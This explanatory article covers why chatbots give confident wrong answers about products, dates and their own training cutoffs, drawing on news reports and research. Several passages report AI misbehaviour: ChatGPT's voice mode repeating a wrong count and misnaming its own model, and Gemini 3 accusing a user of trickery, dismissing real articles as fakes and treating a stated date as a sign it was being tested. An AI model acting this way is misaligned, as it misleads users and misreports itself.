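# Confident chatbot errors about technical specifications, and why they persist in recent models

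## The kinds of error chatbots make about technical products

People now ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude questions they once took to a manual, a shop assistant or a search engine, such as which phone is the newest, how much cache a processor has, or what a graphics card costs. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults surveyed by the consumer group Which? in September 2025 used AI to search the web. Chatbots sometimes get the answers wrong, and their wrong answers tend to read exactly like correct ones. A chatbot may tell a user that a phone released nine months ago is not out yet, or give the cache size of a processor that nobody has made.

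### How a chatbot produces an answer

Behind every chatbot is a language model, a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is often a fragment of a word or number, so a name like "9950X3D" may reach the model in several pieces. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

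$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula does not refer to a product database. If the text so far reads "this processor has an L3 cache of", the model assigns probabilities to various numbers. It completes the sentence whether one number has 95 percent of that probability or ten numbers have roughly equal shares.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Developers repeatedly make small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The model learns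 to give a high probability to a specification that thousands of pages repeat, but for one that appeared on a single datasheet, its best prediction may be whatever is typical of similar products.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on sample conversations and reward answers that human raters or automated graders prefer. This stage shapes the tone of the answers and how often the model abstains, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know." Most of the model's information about products comes from pre-training.

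After training, the model is frozen. According to Stuff's *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong*, a model asked about a phone newer than its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, still answers, but it is guessing. A chatbot without search can draw only on what the model learned in training. In a chatbot with search, the model can produce a search request instead of an answer. Other software then runs the search and adds the text it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer, still token by token. Stuff calls search a patch that helps only when the model uses it.

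### One question, four ways to be wrong

The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced on September 9, starts at $1,199 in the United States. A chatbot asked for that price can make three kinds of error. It might say that no iPhone 18 Pro exists (false denial), give $1,099 because it has confused the phone with the previous year's iPhone 17 Pro (mistaken identity), or identify the right phone but give the wrong price (wrong value). The fourth kind of error is invention, as when a user asks about an "iPhone 18 Pro mini", which Apple does not sell, and the chatbot gives a price, a screen size and a list of colors.

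The easiest error to refute is a chatbot's claim that a real product does not exist, since one page from the manufacturer disproves it. An invented product is harder to disprove because manufacturers do not publish pages about things they never made. The user needs a complete list of real products. For iPhones, Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists every model that runs the current operating system, including the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and shows no mini after the iPhone 13 mini.

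When a chatbot mistakes one product for another, looking up the number can make things worse. For example, a search for an iPhone at $1,099 turns up good pages, which reassure the user. To catch the error, the user has to compare the identifier, the string that names one exact product, character by character with the one in the source. This comparison won't catch a wrong value given for the right product. For that, the user has to check each value against the current price list or datasheet, since a correct screen size is no evidence that the price is correct.

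### Products that nobody had made

In 2023 Avram Piltch, an editor at the computer hardware site Tom's Hardware, asked several chatbots to choose between processors and graphics cards that no company had released. The names were plausible next steps in real product lines. Piltch published the results on the site in *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*.

Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, made up details about products that did not exist at the time. Asked to choose between an "RTX 5090 Ti" from Nvidia and a "Radeon 9900 XT" from AMD, it recommended the Nvidia card for performance, priced the two at $2,499 and $1,999 respectively, and added that the Nvidia card was harder to find. Its table gave the AMD card 16,384 CUDA cores, a kind of processing unit that only Nvidia cards have. It listed AMD's "Ryzen 9 9950X3D" with 32 MB of L3 cache and a top speed of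 5 GHz, which was worse than the 128 MB and 5.7 GHz of the 7950X3D, the real processor it would have replaced. Bard also supplied shopping links, but the one for Best Buy led to a page about the retailer's web presence in Mexico.

Microsoft's Bing Chat went wrong differently. It too compared the 9950X3D with an equally fictional Intel chip, the Core i9-15900K, but its figures matched those of two real processors, the 7950X3D and the Core i9-13900K. One of its cited sources was Tom's Hardware's own comparison of those two. The search had worked, in the sense that it fetched a reliable page, and the figures were true of something. Only the names were wrong. A reader who followed the citation and checked the numbers alone would have found them confirmed. (Humans slip here as well: Piltch's article has "9550X3D" in one place.)

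Piltch tried ChatGPT with two different models, and it declined to answer each time, citing training data that ended in 2021. Piltch called that the correct response, though one of the replies also described ChatGPT as a journalist following AP style.

Bard did better on phones than on processors. When asked about an iPhone 18 while the iPhone 14 was current, it usually answered that Apple had not released the phone, then offered a table of "rumored specs". Piltch took this as a sign that the technology can separate fact from fiction but has blind spots. That seems generous to chatbots as a whole, because Bing Chat treated the iPhone 18 as real and cited three articles about current phones. Google's experimental AI search also treated it as real, relying on two websites that had pages for the imaginary phone. A web page about a product is therefore weak evidence that the product exists, unless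 the page belongs to the manufacturer.

Three years later, on September 18, 2026, Apple put the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on sale. There is still no standard iPhone 18, and according to IBTimes UK's *No iPhone 18 This Autumn?* (2026), Apple is reportedly holding it back until 2027. Bard's "not yet released" was therefore right in 2023 and is still right for the standard model, but it is now wrong if the user means the iPhone 18 line. ChatGPT's answer has held up better because it was a statement about the model's own data, which a product launch cannot make false in the way it can a flat claim that a product does not exist.

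One of the two websites had come close on the details, listing an "A20 Bionic" chip and a 50-megapixel camera. The real phones have an A20 Pro and a 48-megapixel main camera. Extending a numbered series is a decent way to guess the next product's name, but it is much less useful to a buyer who needs the exact part.

### A real phone that ChatGPT denied

Mat Gallagher, a technology editor, encountered the opposite error on June 17, 2025, and described it in T3's *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (2025). Gallagher asked ChatGPT for the best phone for a middle-aged man, and it suggested the iPhone 15 Pro. Asked whether there was anything newer, it replied that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024". Apple had released that phone in September 2024, and Gallagher had reviewed the Pro version. When Gallagher pointed ChatGPT to the review, it suggested "some confusion" and repeated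 that the phone was not out. It said so again when asked for a picture.

Gallagher attributed errors of this kind to "a lack of data", but the rest of the article does not quite support that. When Gallagher reworded the query as "best phone", ChatGPT showed the iPhone 16 series, with pictures. The information was therefore available, but whether it appeared depended on the wording. The advice about the middle-aged man's phone also came without sources, while an earlier query about electric cars had returned links to websites. The chatbot may have searched for the car query and answered the phone query from stored knowledge, although Gallagher did not test this.

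The Columbia Journalism Review found a similar inconsistency when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center gave ChatGPT a prompt that *Wired* had already used and got a different answer. Too little time had passed for OpenAI to have retrained the model, so the answers probably differed because ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched the web. When a chatbot falsely denies something, rewording the question or explicitly asking it to search is therefore more likely to help than arguing with it.

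False denials are not limited to phones. Google's Gemini 3 made one about the year 2025, and an automated code reviewer rejected a valid model name. But chatbots do not always deny that a new product exists. In September 2026 Vijay Shekhar Sharma, the founder of the Indian payments company Paytm, asked four chatbots the same question about Apple's newly announced iPhone Duo, and none denied that the phone existed. Cobrapost's *Paytm CEO Tests Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT on iPhone Duo* (2026) reports that Grok, Gemini and Claude identified the phone and gave specifications, while ChatGPT first asked for more information. The evidence is one person's screenshots, and Cobrapost did not check the specifications.

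### The right product with the wrong facts

Wrong values attract less attention than denials because nothing about them looks strange. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT product cards with prices, pictures and review summaries. *ChatGPT Is Already Bungling Product Recommendations*, by Landymore, relays a test by Jay Peters of The Verge, who asked about the Nintendo Switch 2, a games console then available only for preorder. ChatGPT identified the right console, but it listed Nintendo's own online store among the retailers with rapid sellouts, when that store had not begun sales. It also named a seller called "Store Collectibles" that Peters could not find on Google. The claim about Nintendo's store is a wrong value, though for availability rather than hardware. "Store Collectibles" may be an invention or just a very obscure shop.

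Single cases like this don't show how common the errors are. OpenAI has published an accuracy figure for shopping research, a later feature that it says searches the internet for current prices, specifications and reviews. DesignRush's *ChatGPT Shopping Research* reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluation, the feature reached 52 percent product accuracy on requests with several constraints, compared with 37 percent for ordinary ChatGPT Search. The measure includes how well the answers met the user's requirements, such as price, color, material and specifications.

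In a case from September 2026, a chatbot mixed true and false details. The day before Apple's launch event, a user of the US phone carrier Verizon's app apparently asked its "Ask Verizon" assistant about the coming iPhones and sent screenshots to MacRumors, which published their contents in *iPhone 18 Pro Details Purportedly Leaked By Verizon's AI Assistant* (2026). The answers can be checked against Apple's announcement the next day.

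| Detail | Answer in the screenshots | Apple's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro, starting price | $1,099.99 | $1,199 |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max, starting price | $1,199.99 | $1,299 |
| Colors | Dark Cherry, Titanium Gray, Titanium White, Titanium Black | burgundy, glacier, silver, black |
| Main camera | 48 megapixels, variable aperture | 48 megapixels, variable aperture |
| Chip | A20 Pro | A20 Pro |

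Both wrong prices were those of the iPhone 17 Pro models, and MacRumors pointed out before the launch that the titanium colors resembled the finishes of the 2023 iPhone 15 Pro. The assistant seems to have attributed individual details of older phones to the new one. The details it got right are weak evidence about its sources, since rumors of a variable aperture were already circulating.

The screenshots may not be genuine. MacRumors could not reproduce the exchange, and Verizon told the site that the supposed leak was untrue. PhoneArena's *Verizon denies its AI bot leaked key iPhone 18 Pro details* (2026) adds that the assistant gave no details when a colleague of the writer tried it. So the episode is poor evidence about Verizon's system, but better evidence about readers. Brecher (2026), in *Leak*, repeated the details under a headline calling the phone "surprisingly cheap", but warned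 that the assistant might only be relying on rumors. When PhoneArena asked its readers which of four claims they most wished were true, 60 percent of the 158 votes went to the claim that prices would not change, which turned out to be false.

### Why fluent wording is a poor sign of accuracy

Judging a person's answer by its wording works fairly well, because someone who knows nothing about a processor usually cannot write a specification table for it. A language model can. The layout of such tables and the phrasing of buying advice recur on a vast number of pages, so the model learns them thoroughly, but the number that belongs in a particular cell may have appeared on very few. Bard's table for the AMD card looked like any other specification table, but it listed CUDA cores, which are a feature of Nvidia cards.

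Chatbots also make these errors with pictures. *‘I don't understand how this happens’* (Collins, 2026) reports on a user who gave Gemini a photo of a broken dryer and asked it to draw an arrow to the fault. Gemini found no fault in the photo and added a broken wire to it.

Chatbots can also answer fluently without correcting a mistake in the user's question. Laughlin found that when Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", it gave confident advice without correcting the figure. The allowance, a UK limit on tax-free savings, is £20,000. A buyer who misremembers a laptop's memory limit could get an equally confident answer about which memory to buy.

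A chatbot's persistence in an answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen". It spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but repeated the same count each time the user objected. It had also said that it was running on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand questions to a stronger model but had not done so in the video. The chatbot had made a mistaken-identity error about its own model number, and the user could not have detected it from how the chatbot spoke.

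## Training cutoffs and a model's sense of the current date

In June 2025, ChatGPT told Mat Gallagher that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024", an answer that would have been reasonable a year earlier. Presenting old information as current is a common error about new products. The age of the information depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, and whether the chatbot presents it as old depends partly on the date the model treats as current, which is often wrong.

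### Out of date on the day of release

Developers stop collecting text months before they release a model. Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind described the process in a June 2026 talk, reproduced in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*. Engineers gather and clean the data, pre-train the model on it, then post-train and test the model, often going back and forth between the last two steps. The data is fixed at pre-training. McDonald put the time from then to release at six to twelve months, and said developers often lengthen the gap by reusing datasets for the next generation of models. For example, Google launched a software kit for programmers alongside PaLM 2 in May 2023, but its own models only began to pick it up with Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, in 2024.

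The gap between training cutoff and release is shorter for some recent models. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) noted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. Anthropic's documentation pages for programmers, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, give both dates for those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its launch date. The release date of Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its cutoff comes from a software directory entry, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), so that cutoff is less certain than the other dates.

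| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap, from the end of the cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | just over 4 months |

Two to four months is still enough to miss a product launch. GPT-6 Astra came out the day before Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Fable 5.2 came out two months after the announcement, but its training data ends in June, so it can contain only rumors about the phone.

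The gap also keeps growing after release, because people go on using a model for a year or more. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.1 in service until at least September 2027, when the newest part of its stored knowledge will be more than a year old. Cheaper models can have even older knowledge. In Anthropic's September 2026 range, Claude Opus 5 had a cutoff of May 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5 of January 2026, while the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a cutoff of February 2025, which is 22 months ago as of December 2026. A company that picks the cheapest model for its customer-service assistant may also get the one with the oldest knowledge, and its customers usually can't see which model is answering them.

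### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model's knowledge of products starts to thin out well before its training cutoff, although a single date suggests that it is complete up to that day. People write most of the text about a product after its launch, in reviews, repair guides, forum complaints and comparisons with later products. Apple put the iPhone 17 Pro on sale in September 2025, so a model with a January 2026 cutoff could learn from about four months of such text. If people wrote about a phone at a steady rate for two years, those four months would contain a sixth of the total. Phone reviews cluster around the launch, so the true share is probably larger. It may well be smaller for a server part or a pump controller, because forum threads about them build up slowly.

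Anthropic allows for some of this by publishing two dates. Its "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and its training data cutoff is the date the data ends. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic trained it on data up to July 2025, according to the company's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The training data probably includes a little about products launched in those five months. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives June 2026 as both dates. Taken literally, that would mean the data doesn't thin out at all before the cutoff, which is hard to believe for a product launched in May 2026.

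A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different subjects. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's official description of that model, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but notes that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the Gemini 3 family. This fits McDonald's remark about reused datasets. A user asking about a network switch would need to know which date applies to network hardware.

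The makeup of the training text adds to the problem. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data behind its open model OLMo 2, which has a cutoff of December 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in that data and found that the most frequent year was 2008 in the main pre-training set and 2010 in the smaller, curated set that followed. Part of the reason must be that people write about past years more than about the current one. Still, such text contains far more about old products than about those of the last few months before the cutoff.

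### The developer's date, the model's answer and the measured cutoff

A user can find out where a model's knowledge ends by looking up the date the developer states or by asking the chatbot. Researchers can also measure the cutoff by checking which events of known date the model gets right. These three methods often give different dates.

Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that later information may be unreliable, but Paleka and colleagues argue that it is only a guideline. Some developers may count only the pre-training data, even though they use newer material in post-training. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, that model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. Paleka and colleagues then added a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, claiming that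 the model's cutoff was November 2023, and the model gave the correct date, November 15. The meeting was officially announced on November 8, after the October cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model may only have guessed correctly, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October, but it gave a date only when the prompt stated the later cutoff.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' training cutoffs with questions about the news. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to draw some 8,400 candidate questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, roughly seven for each week. The answers were meant to be impossible to predict, so the date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive qualified, but the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not. The researchers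 put every question to each model, telling it not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where necessary. DeepSeek-V3 then graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On 500 of the questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

In order of date, the grades should drop sharply where the training data ends. To locate the drops, the researchers used an algorithm called PELT, which cuts a series into segments so as to make a total of this form as small as possible:

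$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment}_j)+\beta m$$

Here $m$ is the number of cuts, and $C$ measures the scatter of grades within a segment, commonly as the sum of their squared distances from the segment's mean. An extra cut reduces the scatter but adds a penalty $\beta$, so the algorithm makes one only where the average grade changes enough for the cut to reduce the scatter by more than $\beta$. The researchers need not choose the number of cuts in advance, so they can find several boundaries in one model. They also counted abstentions separately, because a model may decline to answer a question even if its training data contained the answer.

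The cutoff dates for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, span almost two years. Anthropic gives January 2025, while the model's answer was April 2024. PELT found boundaries in February 2023 and December 2024, which divide the results as follows. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that an abstention scores 0.

| Date of the events | Mean grade (0 to 2) | Questions declined | Mean grade on questions answered |
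|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | about 1.75 |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | about 1.75 |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1 |

The December 2024 boundary nearly matches Anthropic's date, while the model's own answer is nine months too early. The February 2023 boundary is harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pre-trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a limited amount of newer text. Such an addition would be normal practice. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes a middle stage of training in which developers use smaller amounts of high-quality data.

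The benchmark's other results cast doubt on that explanation. At least eleven models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, have their first boundary on either February 19 or February 26, 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have frozen their data in the same fortnight, so something common to all these models probably changed at that point, either in the benchmark's questions or in the public web text that developers train on. The later questions were answerable, since xAI's Grok-4 kept a steady grade until late 2024.

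Claude Sonnet 4's lower grade after February 2023 seems to come from abstention. It answered fewer questions about 2023 and 2024, but was about as accurate as before on those it did answer. For someone asking about a laptop from 2024, declining to answer is a fairly harmless failure. Other models did worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a measured boundary of September 2023. On questions about later events, it declined only 32.2 percent and had a mean grade of 0.19. Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 12.6 percent. These models had an explicit invitation to write "I don't know", which most users do not think to give.

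A chatbot's own answer about its cutoff is usually too early. Of the 23 models for which Pęzik and colleagues list a developer's cutoff date, 17 gave an earlier date and none gave a later one. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years before OpenAI's listed date of July 2024. This is probably because a model has no record of its own training to consult, and its training data contains more about older years and older chatbots. Users who rely on a chatbot's answer will therefore tend to be too cautious about how recent its knowledge is.

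LLMLagBench covers news, not products, and a phone's price may reach a model later or less reliably than news of a celebrity's death. The researchers also warn that DeepSeek-V3, which grades the answers, could give a wrong answer a high grade because it sounds reasonable. For example, a model asked when George Foreman died (in March 2025) might answer that he is still alive, which is the same kind of error as ChatGPT's answer about the iPhone 16.

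### The implied year and the stated year

A model's knowledge cutoff describes its training data but does not determine what year the model treats as current when it writes an answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University found that the year implied by a model's grammar can differ from the year it names.

They started from verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a language model is likely to continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2060 there", it is more likely to continue with "will" or "is". The researchers added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They then looked for the earliest year at which the past tense becomes the less likely of the two:

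$$y^{*}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past})<p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

The researchers call $y^{*}$ the associative current year; "implied year" is a plainer name. They grouped the present tense with the future because English also uses the present tense for scheduled events. In each model they tested, the five verb forms together accounted for more than 90 percent of the next-token probability on average, so the measure leaves out little. Other sentence patterns gave similar years. The researchers relied on tense because questions about current facts did not give a clear year.

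They measured the implied year in 13 base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. The largest had 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and none had a cutoff later than December 2023. On average, the implied year was off from the cutoff by 0.85 years, or about 10 months. An older method, which relies on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to about nine months, although one model was then off by five years. Of the 13 implied years, four matched the year of the cutoff, eight were too early and one was too late. One would expect the estimates to lean early if there is little text about the final months before the cutoff.

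The implied year seems to come from the wording of the pre-training text. When the Allen Institute moved from its general web data to its curated set, the implied year of the smaller OLMo 2 model rose from 2021 to 2023. The researchers also counted how often each year occurred with each tense in the two datasets, and the year these counts implied also rose.

The researchers measured which year a model states by averaging its answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. Before post-training, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2's answers averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on sample conversations, all ten prompts produced 2023.

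The researchers then changed the sample conversations to see what caused this. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the retrained model still gave a single year for every prompt, but that year was 2021. When they kept all the examples and added 200 to the years, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers consistent, and the years in the conversations determined which year the model gave.

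The researchers ran two further experiments on the internal computations of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. To study the implied year, they searched the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, for a single direction that distinguishes past from future. They found one at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt containing a different year, the verb tense changed to match. They found no such direction in a model with random, untrained parameters.

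To test what influenced the year the model stated, the researchers switched off small parts of the network and recorded how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered varied with the wording of the prompt, so "What is the date today?" and "Current year:" did not share a consistent pathway. The first token of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it was unrelated to time.

### What telling a chatbot the date can change

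Developers often put the date in the system prompt, as Meta does with its Llama 3 models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well this works by telling the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250. A version they fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt stated the correct year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses was correct in only 1.7 percent. When told it was 2041, for example, the model stated 2041 but used verb tenses that implied 2024. A version without this fine-tuning stated the correct year about half the time, and its implied year was correct in 1.4 percent of cases. Across all these tests, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

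Stronger methods also failed to move the stated and implied years together. After fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years, the model stated a year within one year of the target for all eight targets, but the implied year matched for only one. Editing the model's parameters to change the link between years and tenses brought the implied year within six years of each target, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023.

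The 1.7 percent comes from a very small model, and larger ones gave mixed results. With a year in the system prompt, three Qwen 3.5 models stated the right year every time. The implied year was right for at most about 1 percent of targets in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions, but for 53.3 percent in the 27-billion-parameter version. Size does not fully explain the results, since Google's Gemma 3, also with 27 billion parameters, was right for only 29.6 percent on the stated year and 25.6 percent on the implied year. The leading models of 2026 may respond to a date much better than OLMo 2 does, but the study doesn't show whether they do because it tested only open models.

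A date in the system prompt is still worth including, because it is easy to add and usually corrects the answer to "What year is it?" The results suggest that it may not correct everything else that depends on the year. A chatbot could give today's date correctly and, a few sentences later, describe last year's phone as upcoming. The date also adds no product information. If a model has a January 2026 cutoff and the prompt gives the date as December 2026, the model still has no text about the iPhone 18 Pro's launch. At best it can infer that eleven months have passed and Apple has probably released new phones.

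Van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb tenses and stated years, but did not test whether models make that inference or how often they deny that a real product exists. The implied year may contribute to false denials such as Gemini 3's about the year 2025, or it may affect little beyond grammar. A direct test would ask chatbots about products launched after their cutoffs, with and without the date in the system prompt, and count the denials.

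## How an unfamiliar product is judged not to exist

A chatbot asked about a phone that came out after its knowledge cutoff can truthfully say that it has no information about the phone. To say that the phone does not exist, it must also assume that it would have information about the phone if the phone were real. That assumption is sound for a complete list, such as Apple's own list of iPhones, so the absence of an iPhone 18 Pro mini from that list shows that Apple doesn't sell one. A model's stored knowledge is close to complete for the names of famous phones launched well before the cutoff, but it is patchy for pump controllers of the same age and contains at most rumors about products launched after the cutoff.

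### When an unrecognized name is probably real

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a product is real when the model fails to recognize its name. Let $q$ be the share of product questions that concern invented products. Let $v$ be the share of those invented products that the model fails to recognize, and $u$ the share of questions about real products in which it fails to recognize the product. Then

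$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{unrecognized})=\frac{(1-q)\,u}{(1-q)\,u+q\,v}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of questions concern invented products and that the model fails to recognize 90 percent of them. (The other 10 percent look familiar enough to pass, as the 9950X3D did with Bard in 2023.) At the cutoff, the model also fails to recognize 1 percent of the real products people ask about. Later, new launches raise that share to 10 percent. For 10,000 questions, this gives the following numbers.

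| | At the cutoff | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Invented products the model fails to recognize | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Real products the model fails to recognize | 98 of 9,800 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Share of unrecognized products that are real | 35% | 84% |

At the cutoff, a chatbot that denies the existence of every product it fails to recognize is right in 180 cases and wrong in 98, which is defensible. Later, it makes 980 false denials and still makes 180 correct ones. The frozen model has not changed, and users are no more likely than before to ask about invented products.

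With these numbers, denials are wrong more often than right once $u$ passes about 1.8 percent. A chatbot without search could plausibly reach that level within a few months of its cutoff, since people tend to ask about new phones more than old ones.

A model with the date in its system prompt could in principle correct for this by becoming more willing to accept unfamiliar names as time passes. But a model whose implied year stays near its cutoff, like most of those that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, may in effect keep using the 1 percent. The form of the name also provides some evidence of whether a product exists, because "iPhone 18 Pro" is the expected successor to the iPhone 17 Pro, while a mini would revive a line that ended with the iPhone 13. That evidence is weak on its own, since the processors Avram Piltch invented were also expected successors.

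The chatbot can also avoid guessing whether the product exists by answering, "I have no information about this product, and it may be newer than my training data." This is true for all 1,160 unrecognized products in the later case, but the 180 users who asked about something nobody makes would have been better off hearing that it doesn't exist.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In the best-known false denial by a recent model, Google's Gemini 3 said that the year was not 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had access to the model one day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he told it that the date was November 17, 2025, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the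 images.

Karpathy eventually noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini 3 found the same headlines, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and reversed its position. It apologized for "gaslighting" Karpathy and wrote that its internal clock had been wrong. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the same two causes as BusinessGhana: training data that ended in 2024 and the missing internet connection. Karpathy also suspected that this was an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt, so users of the released version may not have seen denials this persistent.

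Missing data explains why Gemini 3 started from the wrong year, but not why the articles failed to change its answer. Bayes' rule in its odds form suggests a reason:

$$\frac{P(\text{2025}\mid E)}{P(\text{trick}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{2025})}{P(\text{trick})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{2025})}{P(E\mid\text{trick})}$$

Here $E$ is the evidence. A user can easily produce an article dated November 2025, whether the year really is 2025 or the user is playing a trick with an image generator. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and the article barely changes the odds. Ten more articles from the same user add little. Results from the model's own search tool are harder for a user to forge, so the fraction is much larger for them. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 computes anything like this, but the account fits Karpathy's case, since he had already pasted in search results and what changed was how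 they reached the model.

The released version also had trouble with search results. Gemini 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and over the following months users posted excerpts on discussion forums. In February 2026, one user asked who led the US Department of War. In its reasoning, Gemini dismissed news pages from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality, but it then gave the right name. When asked about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculative. When another user asked it to edit a newsletter about current events, it treated the text as fiction set in an imagined 2025.

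Some developers include the date in the prompt to prevent such errors, but in one of these excerpts the model treated it as further evidence that it was in a test. The final answers were still mostly right, so a user who never opened the reasoning would have noticed little beyond some delay.

Gemini 2.5 did this before Gemini 3. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes how the model came across dates in 2025 while working on a script. In its reasoning, it called them "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the clock on the user's machine. When the user objected, the model apologized and then wrote that April 3, 2025 was about a year away.

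### Where Gemini's doubts about the date come from

Forum users offered two main explanations for Gemini 3's behavior. One was that Google had trained the model on so many test-like tasks that it treated anything surprising as another test. The other was that the doubts were a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Both are reasonable guesses by outsiders.

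Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a research update from June 2026, calls the behavior "date confusion" and defines it as skepticism, in the model's reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) The researchers used 800 prompts that asked models to summarize documents from 2026, and an automated rater measured the share of responses that expressed this skepticism.

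Researchers fine-tuned copies of a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pre-training only. Every copy was trained on the same 10,000 prompts from the training set of the open model Olmo 3, but the sample answers came from different models. Date confusion appeared with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not appear with Olmo's original answers, which two Chinese models had written, and the result was similar with answers by two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Since the prompts and the pre-trained model were identical each time, the sample answers caused the difference.

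The researchers then narrowed down which answers mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date.

| Sample answers for the 734 date-related prompts | Sample answers for the other prompts | Date confusion after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini's | Almost as much as with all of Gemini's answers |

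Surprisingly, the last row shows that even with the date-related examples deleted, the rest of Gemini's answers were enough to bring the behavior back. The researchers suggest that date confusion fits the general character of those answers, so the model falls back on it when it has no example to the contrary. They don't know whether this is the reason or whether the model generalizes from milder examples that the filter missed. Either way, showing the model better answers to the same prompts worked.

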